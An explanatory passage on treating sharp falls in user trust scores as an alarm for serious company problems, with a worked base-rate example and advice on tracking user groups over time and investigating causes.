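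Suppose a company has a serious problem that users can notice in 20 of 1,000 weeks. Trust falls sharply in 12 of those 20 weeks, and in 49 of the other 980 for harmless reasons such as an unpopular redesign. The company therefore has a serious problem in 12 of the 61 weeks when trust falls sharply, or about 20%, compared with 2% of all weeks. About four in five sharp falls are false alarms, but a false alarm leads only to an unneeded investigation, so sharp falls may well be worth checking.

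A steady trust score is much less informative than a sharp fall. In a week without a sharp fall, the chance of a serious problem is 8 in 939, or about 0.9%. This gives some reassurance about problems that users can notice, but none about a secret sale of their data. A company that took its steady score as proof of ethical conduct would have no reason to look for such a sale.

The alarm can miss even visible problems. An average can hide a steep fall among a minority of users, as in the example of the bank that closed its helpline. A harm that grows slowly over three years may never cause a sharp weekly drop. Companies therefore need to track groups of users separately and over longer periods, and to take individual warnings seriously, as OpenAI should have done when expert testers said GPT-4o felt slightly off.

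After an alarm, the company should look for the cause before trying to raise the score. Investigators are much more likely to find it if they ask the unhappy users what they noticed and compare their answers with the incident records and the latest software changes.
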